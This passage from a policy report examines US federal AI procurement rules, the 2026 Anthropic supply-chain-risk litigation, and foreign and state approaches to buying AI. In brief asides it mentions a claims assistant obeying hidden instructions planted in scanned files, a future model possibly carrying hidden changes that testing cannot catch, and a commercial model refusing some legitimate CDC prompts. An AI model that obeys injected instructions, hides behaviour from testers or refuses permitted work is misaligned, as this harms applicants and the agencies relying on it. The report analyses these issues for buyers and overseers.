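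Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models and about its own role in servicing them. It got the same changes and declined to comment on the final text.

A trade association took up the limits of a contractor's control. In the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), firms that sell to the government objected that many contractors only pass on someone else's model. They could not guarantee that it was neutral, stop its developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer reveal the intermediate steps behind an answer. GSA moved on all three points:

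- In place of neutrality, the supplier must now make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity.
- Firms that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance may see government data, but only as far as the contract requires.
- The supplier must summarise intermediate steps only to the extent that the system performs and records them.

The Professional Services Council (2026), which also represents contractors, had welcomed several of the June revisions but wanted a phased timetable. The clause instead took effect for new contracts three weeks after GSA issued it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, saw "many improvements" in the final text but still thought parts of it could keep companies out of government work.

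The civil-liberties groups Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn criticised the "unbiased AI principles" in a joint letter. GSA cut the list of principles and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term (Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

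The principles still apply because Order 14319 binds agencies, which must still request the documents in M-26-04. GSA's clause also still requires suppliers to provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the principles. GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know what that phrase meant, and worried that it could become code for refusing to work with a supplier over content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final version less open to political use than the drafts, though an official could still try to coerce a supplier.

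GSA replied in general terms that it had reduced duplicate work, clarified definitions and made the clause more commercially workable. That doesn't answer McSherry's objection, because an official who dislikes a model's answer on immigration could still run a test, call the result ideological and suspend the model, and the supplier would have no agreed definition to use in contesting the decision.

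### The duties in force

The first deadline, described in the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), requires a contractor to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. If an engineer at the cloud host used claim files to train another product, for example, the integrator would have three days to report it. If the assistant wrongly recommended refusing 200 applicants, the integrator might have nothing to report, because the clause requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy. The deadline therefore doesn't replace the 72-hour report on serious AI incidents that OMB dropped in 2025. The benefits agency would have to write a separate term requiring reports of harm to applicants.

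The clause's seven-day notice of weaker safeguards or worse performance also covers material changes that increase bias or make the model's answers less truthful. According to the technology writer Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and the harm found.

Zava points out that the seven days run from the day the supplier identifies the problem, so the agency gets no advance warning. For example, a developer might update the model on 2 March, and the integrator might find in a test on 30 March that the assistant now obeys hidden instructions in 6% of scanned files, up from 2%. The notice would be due by 6 April, five weeks after the update. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year would have handled about 9,600 in that time. An integrator that never tests would identify no problems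 and would not have to give notice, which gives it a reason not to test. The agency can correct this by requiring a test every month and after each known update.

When a supplier plans to replace a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 days for a major version, or at least 15 days for a minor one. If an outside provider retires the model, the integrator must notify the agency within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor.

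In a real case that Zava gives, Anthropic told its customers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on 30 November. An integrator that took all five business days to pass on the notice would have told its agency on 7 October. The agency would have had 54 days left, enough for a 30-day trial and some repairs if the trial began promptly. If a developer gave only 30 days' notice, the agency would not have time for the full trial.

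Suppliers must provide documents on request. In the March draft, GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", including system cards, known limitations, performance figures and whatever else the agency needed for its impact assessment. A supplier could therefore comply without running new tests. For systems that work in several steps, the final clause also requires a record of the system's actions, the models that handled each request and the sources consulted. The benefits agency could use this record to see which pages of a file the assistant retrieved before recommending a refusal. It should not treat the record as the model's reasons, since GSA wrote that it is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

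The government may also run its own automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and any other factor it chooses. These tests are valuable because they run on the system as the supplier has configured it for government users. A test of the bare model would miss the integrator's filter and the agency's forms, where many of the faults may lie. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so the integrator couldn't use them to prohibit automated testing.

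The final wording lets the agency suspend the assistant immediately after a bad result. Both drafts tied the right to suspend to performance problems, which the supplier could have argued it had solved. The final wording helps an agency that hears a credible report of harm and wants to suspend the assistant before investigating. It helps less if the agency no longer has enough caseworkers to process claims by hand.

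If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the supplier must help pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the integrator would owe at most $500,000. If moving the claims histories and retraining the staff cost $800,000, the agency would pay the other $300,000. The cap lets small suppliers estimate their risk, but the agency would bear much of the bill when it has become dependent on a supplier, which is when leaving costs most. When a contract ends, the supplier must also permanently delete government data and custom work, including the weights of any model it tuned for the agency, and document the deletion in writing.

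### Did the November update carry the clause?

GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November 2026. No public record appears to confirm that the update included it.

When an agency orders from the schedule, the supplier's schedule contract may be years old and lack the new clause. GSA (2026) instructs its staff in a deviation memo to follow the new text, but signed contracts don't change until someone modifies them. Before ordering the claims assistant, the benefits agency should check the integrator's schedule contract for the clause and, if it isn't there, ask the contracting officer to add it to the order.

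### Which safety-test results a supplier owes

None of the three documents requires a supplier to hand over the developer's full safety-test results. Nor does any of them require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to reach a particular score. The documents create narrower duties:

| Evidence | Does the agency get it? |
|---|---|
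| A description of the supplier's test procedures | Yes, under M-25-22 |
| Results of the agency's own evaluation, if the supplier runs it | Yes, under M-25-22 |
| The developer's published card | The agency must request a card, but the developer decides what goes in it |
| Results of bias evaluations | Only if the agency decides to ask |
| How the supplier evaluated a harmful change, and what it found | Yes, under GSA's clause, once the supplier has identified the change |
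| Unpublished results on cyber or biological risks | No general duty |
| Unpublished results on attacks against safeguards | No general duty |

The finding about long scans would probably stay in the developer's internal report. The seven-day notice doesn't apply, because the weakness was there from the start and nothing has changed. A document request could yield the report only if the integrator had a copy, and the developer could argue for withholding it under the trade-secret exception that GSA added in June. The agency is still most likely to learn of the weakness by running its own tests.

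An agency can negotiate for more. The solicitation could require each bidder to provide the developer's test results on hidden instructions, separated by length and type of document, or a written statement that the developer refused to share them. The integrator would then have to ask the developer before bidding, and the agency could weigh a refusal while it still had other bidders to choose from.

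## Can a military buyer override a supplier's safety limits?

The benefits agency has trouble getting safety terms into its contract, but in a major defence dispute of 2026, the supplier wanted such terms and the buyer wanted them removed. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, failed to make Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its Claude models. Rather than simply buying from someone else, the department also declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two different laws. In September, a federal appeals court let one of those declarations stand.

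### What applies where the civilian rules stop

OMB's memos on using and buying AI don't cover AI that is part of a national security system. The law defines these systems mostly by what they do rather than by which department owns them, and includes those used for intelligence, for command and control of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. The memos therefore don't cover a tool that picks targets, but they may cover one that answers soldiers' questions about parental leave.

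President Biden filled part of the gap in October 2024 with a national security memorandum on AI. The accompanying framework banned a few uses, such as removing people from the process by which a president decides to use nuclear weapons. It required testing and risk assessment for high-impact uses, much as M-24-10 did for civilian agencies, and it also allowed waivers. The memorandum's standing is uncertain because Biden issued it to carry out Order 14110, which Trump has since revoked.

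Weapons fall under a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but it requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding. The department can waive those reviews when the military need is urgent, and it can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

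Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. The defence authorisation acts for 2024 and 2025 required the department to report changes to the directive and approvals of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act required it to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. None of these rules gives a supplier any say in how the military uses its model, so Anthropic had to rely on its contract terms.

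### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

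Anthropic's terms for these customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. It could not see the department's prompts, and the monitoring built into Claude Gov could not block an answer.

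In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

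Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He told the department that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how it ran operations.

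Two incidents added to the department's distrust. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected, at a December meeting, that the department would call them in real time if it needed an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

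Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was too important to lose, which conflicted with the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous to use. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

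### The order to stop using Claude

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order that.

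Civilian agencies began to comply that day. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. One company that had built on Claude switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. If the integrator had done the same with the claims assistant, the benefits agency's test on 2,000 past claims would no longer have been much use, since a different model is likely to fail on different files.

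Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Its only risk analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, although the department's rules assign that assessment to its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract wording.

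### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two statutes, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. The first, section 3252 of title 10, covers only the Defense Department's national security systems. Anthropic challenged that designation before Judge Lin in San Francisco. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies across federal purchasing, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

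Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation. It saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported, and did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
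|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, it is aimed at sabotage and other covert acts | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, since nothing urgent justified acting first | Yes, since the need for speed allowed notice afterwards |
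| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The department won, 2–1 |

Part of the difference comes from the statutes' wording. Section 3252 concerns an adversary that may "subvert" a system, while the 2018 act also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, he read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive needed (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law.

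Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

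The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. Anthropic gave Lin unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government then dropped its claim about mid-operation sabotage and argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test each new version with prompts that imitate real missions before approving it. Katsas thought this testing was not enough, because Anthropic shapes each version through training and the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber".

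Katsas was right that testing cannot rule out every hidden behaviour. But the department conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Concern about hidden behaviour would therefore justify stricter tests for every supplier, and it does little to explain why the department excluded only one. The government's other dealings with Anthropic also make the danger look smaller. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports in the court record describe the National Security Agency deploying it.

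The two courts reached different conclusions on free speech from largely the same events. The D.C. Circuit could point out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the trouble began when it refused the contract term. Lin noted that the two restrictions had also existed for years, while the department praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had grown. The refusal was clearly one cause, but that passage makes it hard to accept that speech played no part.

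The D.C. Circuit did not review Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's wider boycott, so Lin's ruling still governs both. It also did not decide whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to supply a model without its restrictions, because Hegseth never carried out that threat. It is also unclear how far the majority's reading extends. The 2018 act is not limited to defence, so the head of a civilian agency could in principle exclude a supplier over an ordinary licence term. The agency would have to show a risk to national security, however, which would be difficult if it were buying AI to handle disability claims.

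The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month, so the parties had apparently not settled.

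### Who should decide?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a company decides which lawful operations its product may support, its lawyers' view of what counts as "mass" surveillance could determine whether an intelligence operation goes ahead. Another supplier might set different limits, and a commander using both products would have to follow two sets of private rules on top of the law.

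A military buyer also needs to know that a tool will work when it is needed. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer wrote the statement for the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, an officer might have had to phone a company before using a tool in an emergency. Restrictions can also block work unintentionally. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

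Anthropic's case depends on the difference between a lawful use and a safe one. If only one vehicle in a hundred is military, a model that classifies 99% of vehicles correctly can still be wrong about half of those it flags as military. Someone who knows only the 99% figure might authorise strikes based on it. The developer is likely to know where else the model fails, for example in bad weather or with unfamiliar vehicles.

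The department knows how many civilian vehicles are on the road, what other evidence the crew has, and who checks each target, while the developer doesn't. The department's own directive also already requires realistic tests. So on autonomous weapons, the two sides disagreed more about who has the final say on the evidence than about whether reliability matters. An elected government has the better claim to the final say, provided it has seen the developer's evidence and can't force the developer to take part.

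Reliability matters less to the argument about surveillance. Amodei's main objection was that the law permits too much surveillance, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse. Congress is the right body to set the limits for the whole country. Until it does, a company can reasonably decline to sell its models for surveillance, just as it can decline any other customer.

The government's case is weakest on what it did after the refusal. Lin agreed that the department could choose any supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The department argued that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products, which is a real problem because the department may not know which models a subcontractor uses. But Michael did not raise this problem in his memo, and nothing in Lin's record shows that the department considered a narrower solution, such as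 a contract term barring Claude from particular systems.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break. In the terms it published, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and agreed to limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but tied those limits largely to existing law and department policy, including Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. It also planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work, Axios reported that February.

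Anthropic wanted its two bans to apply even to uses that law and policy would allow. OpenAI mostly promised that the department would follow rules it already had to follow, and added technical safeguards. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater". He had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot test how well the safeguards work.

The department's choice fits poorly with the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. Anthropic restricted uses only by contract and had no technical means of blocking them. Safeguards that a supplier runs in the cloud could block a request in the middle of an operation, which looks more like "denying" a product's function. The department accepted the supplier with more technical control and excluded the one with less, so it seems to have cared more about the contract wording and the relationship than about the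 technology.

### What happens to a warning

Suppose a developer finds that its model misidentifies one vehicle in fifty in drone footage taken in heavy rain. It could warn the department, warn it and also insist on a ban on that use, or say nothing. Since September, insisting on the ban has carried a risk of exclusion. A warning alone should be safe, because the D.C. Circuit based its decision on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

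A cautious supplier may doubt that. In his memo, Michael also counted it against Anthropic that its leadership had "questioned" the use of Claude in an operation. This may be the part of the episode that most damages safety. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, so asking people is one of its few ways to learn how a model performs in the field. Companies that expect such questions to appear in a risk assessment will ask fewer of them. Hegseth also remarked that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which signalled to suppliers that he saw silence as a point in their favour.

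No one has yet measured whether suppliers have become quieter. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned of a chill on "professional debate". These are predictions, mostly from people who supported Anthropic in court.

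Suppliers also have reasons to report more. A company that has agreed to allow all lawful uses can no longer prevent a harmful one, so a written warning is its best defence if the model fails and investigators ask who knew of the fault. The department's own testers might also find a fault that the company didn't report. But both reasons favour a private, carefully worded notice to the buyer, which would not help other agencies using the same model.

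The buyer also loses information when it punishes refusals. A supplier that gives up a contract worth up to $200 million because it thinks its model is unfit for a use gives much stronger evidence that it believes its warning than one that adds a cautious sentence to a system card, which any supplier can do without giving anything up. If refusing can also exclude the supplier from other contractors' defence work, fewer companies will refuse, and the department will find it harder to tell a serious warning from a routine one.

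The department could reduce this problem without giving any supplier a veto. Its contracts could require developers to report known failures that matter for the planned use. The department could also promise in those contracts not to exclude a supplier for reporting a failure or raising a question about performance in the field. Officials would still decide whether to use the model in heavy rain, but they would know about the failure affecting one vehicle in fifty.

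## How do other governments buy AI?

Suppose the integrator also offers the claims assistant to benefits agencies in Lisbon, Ottawa, London and Canberra, and to a county office in California. The assistant has the same weakness with long scans everywhere, but each buyer has a different way of finding out. EU lawmakers placed duties directly on suppliers so that agencies would have less to negotiate. Canada's federal government ties its safeguards to a risk score. Britain and Australia rely heavily on public statements, and American cities share contract language because few can bargain alone.

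| Buyer | What it can get from suppliers that US federal rules do not require | Weak point in practice |
|---|---|---|
| EU public bodies | Accuracy testing, and incident reports to a regulator, under general law | The duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| Canadian federal departments | Copies of every released version of the software | Departments score themselves, and an unknown answer lowers the score |
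| British departments | A statement of whether the bidder used AI to write its bid, if the buyer asks | Nobody outside the department checks the public record |
| Australian agencies | Ready-made terms on suppliers' own use of AI | Agencies can leave the terms out |
| US cities | Answers to 23 standard questions, and a plan for AI incidents | Many suppliers give no test results |
| California | Attestations about a supplier's policies, if the state adopts them | An attestation contains no error rate |

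### Supplier duties in European law

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU's AI Act as essentially product safety legislation, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Under the Act, the integrator is the "provider" of the claims assistant and the benefits agency is its "deployer", and each has duties regardless of their contract. The integrator must test the assistant's accuracy, include the accuracy figures and known limits in the instructions for use it gives the agency, protect the system against manipulated inputs, and report serious incidents to a regulator.

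The AI Act also requires the integrator to agree in writing with the developer on the information and technical access the integrator needs to comply. This applies even if the developer never handles claim files, a case GSA's clause may not cover. The developer could still argue that the integrator doesn't need its finding about long scans, but the integrator would have a legal basis for requesting it.

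Before first using the assistant, the agency itself must assess the effects on fundamental rights: who is affected, how often staff will use the system, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The agency must send the results to the regulator and register its use of the assistant in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. The people who oversee the assistant need the training and authority to overrule it. The agency must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. OMB stopped requiring this kind of notice in 2025.

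The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to that category. But the Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk label if it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, which raises a question similar to the American one over "principal basis". The supplier is the first to judge whether a system meets those conditions. The claims assistant would be unlikely to qualify because it recommends refusals. The exemption also excludes systems that profile people, which probably includes software that reads a medical history to judge whether someone is disabled.

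These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers had planned to start the high-risk rules in August 2026, but on 16 June Parliament gave final approval to a delay. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), the delay followed industry pressure and concern that the EU would not publish its supporting guidance in time. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the claims assistant, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Europe's law is stronger as written, but US federal agencies have had a binding duty to test high-impact AI since April 2026, while European agencies' duties under the Act will start in December 2027 at the earliest.

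A European agency can get some of the same protection earlier by contract. An EU group of public buyers published updated model clauses on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary on how to adapt them. The full version follows the AI Act, so an agency that signed it in January 2027 could hold the integrator to similar duties eleven months before the law does. The clauses are voluntary, so the integrator would have to agree to them. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that the text is a work in progress and not the Commission's official position.

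Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, criticised the approach before EU lawmakers had finished the Act, warning in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that clauses copied from the Act would be a "conveyor belt" for its shortcomings. For example, the Act calls for an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number, so an agency that copied its wording into a contract for the claims assistant would still have to decide how many invented rules to accept. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells also expected most purchases to use the light version and saw a risk that buyers would choose it strategically. An integrator that successfully argued its tool was merely preparatory would avoid both the legal duties and the tougher contract.

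### Canada's risk score

Canada uses four levels of risk instead of OMB's single high-impact threshold. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which dates from 2019, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system is covered even if it only supports a decision. A department therefore can't exclude the claims assistant just because a caseworker signs the letter. Friedler wanted a similar test in the United States, based on whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The directive also covers software that follows rules written by people, so it would have applied to a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS.

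Officials fill in a questionnaire to find the level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. The claims assistant might score as follows.

| Risk area | Maximum | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 3 |
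| Impact on people | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 169 | 95 |

The total of 95 is 56% of the maximum. Scores from 51% to 75% are Level III, or "high impact". Under the directive's 2023 text, Level III means that:

- a person must make the final decision
- the head of the department must approve the system
- at least one outside expert must review it, and the department must publish the review or a summary
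- every applicant who is refused must get an explanation in plain language
- the department must publish a description of the system
- staff must complete training courses

If the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, its risk score falls by 15%. With 61 points out of 77, the assistant stays at Level III. With 62, its risk score drops from 95 to 80.75, which is 48% of the maximum and puts it at Level II. Under the 2023 text, a Level II system could make decisions without direct human involvement and needed no special approval. One more point for a consultation could therefore let the department remove the caseworker from the final decision, even though the assistant would be no more accurate.

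A worse flaw is that officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose the integrator refuses to explain how its model works or where its data came from, and the score falls by eleven points to 84, just under 50%. The assistant is then at Level II again. A supplier can therefore reduce its customer's duties by withholding information. The tool would work better if an unknown answer counted as the riskiest one, since officials would then have a reason to press the supplier.

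Canada asks suppliers for access to their software that no US federal rule requires. Under the 2023 text, a department that used proprietary software had to obtain and keep every released version of it. The government also had to retain the right to test those versions for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to bring in outside auditors. If an applicant challenged a refusal a year later, an investigator could run the same file through the version that processed it. Such a test is harder when the software depends on a frontier model, because developers usually sell access over the cloud and keep the model itself. The department would probably get the integrator's software but no copy of the model.

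Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed testing for accuracy as well as bias, and recording complaints and each time a person overrode the system. Those records would help the benefits agency find its assistant's weaknesses, for example if a caseworker overrides it on every long scan.

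Canada, like NIST, has had trouble saying how good a system must be. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary committee that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to openparliament.ca. Departments also answer the questionnaire about their own projects. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's new public AI register, observes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and on how they carry the assessments out. But departments, unlike American agencies, must publish the results, so an outsider can see how officials reached the score and challenge an answer that looks too low.

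### Public records in Britain and Australia

British officials publish descriptions of their tools in a common format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record names the supplier and explains what the tool does, what data it uses and what risks the department has identified. Suppliers can read the template before they bid to see what their customer will have to publish. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate and complete.

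No outside body checks the records in Britain's algorithm register. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the register with China's, calls the British system "self-declared transparency without review and verification". The system relies on internal norms, with no external enforcement. By January 2025, almost a year after the government made the register's standard mandatory for central departments, they had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. American inventories list far more uses, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the British standard covers only tools that strongly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. British records also tend to describe each tool in more depth than American inventory entries do.

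Britain's advice to buyers is mostly optional. A Cabinet Office procurement note suggests questions that buyers can ask bidders, including whether they used AI to write the bid and whether the service uses AI. An accurate answer to the second question would reveal that the integrator uses a chatbot to write its monitoring reports. OMB leaves each agency to decide whether to ask for that disclosure. The AI Playbook, published by the government in February 2025, sets out ten principles for officials and advises them to involve their purchasing colleagues from the start. Neither document requires suppliers to provide test results.

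Australia has had a government-wide AI policy since September 2024. Each agency must name an official accountable for carrying it out and publish a statement on how it uses AI. The policy excludes defence and the intelligence agencies. A revision that took effect in December 2025 added impact assessments for some uses. These assessments matter more than the statements to someone claiming benefits, because an agency's general statement can be accurate without mentioning how often any particular system is wrong.

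Australia also has model clauses that agencies can add to contracts, covering both the AI systems they buy and suppliers' use of AI in their own work. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists them alongside the EU and GovAI versions. It cautions buyers that unrealistic demands on transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. A small agency that demands a guarantee that a system will never invent a rule may get no bids. It would do better to ask for the measured rate of invented rules and the right to check it.

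### What American states can ask

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on AI suppliers on 30 March 2026. The California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents it as a response to weaker federal standards. The order gave two state departments 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications in which suppliers would attest to and explain their policies. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest" because the state might not write the recommendations into its contracts. California's separate law on frontier developers applies whether or not they sell to the state.

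The order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain risk designations and issue guidance for state purchasing, according to the law firm Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* (2026). Newsom signed it less than a month after the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. California can therefore decide for itself whether an excluded company is dangerous, which gives a developer in a dispute with Washington another large public customer. The order does not require departments to revisit existing contracts, as Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes, so the new certifications would not apply to a long contract already in place, just as new OMB terms do not.

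Virginia separates two decisions that buyers often combine. Officials first decide whether to use AI for the task at all. They then use the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* to judge whether a particular supplier's system is acceptable, considering transparency, bias testing, security and training data, and the answers inform the contract. A third document covers operation. At the benefits agency, this order would reveal the lack of evidence on long scans before anyone drafted a contract clause.

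Michigan's experience is a reason to look at the contract. The Federation of American Scientists notes that little attention went to how the state had negotiated and structured the MiDAS contract, even after the false fraud findings became public. In 2022 the state replaced MiDAS with a Deloitte system projected to cost about $78 million over ten years, and nobody seriously examined whether the state's purchasing had improved.

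### What suppliers tell cities

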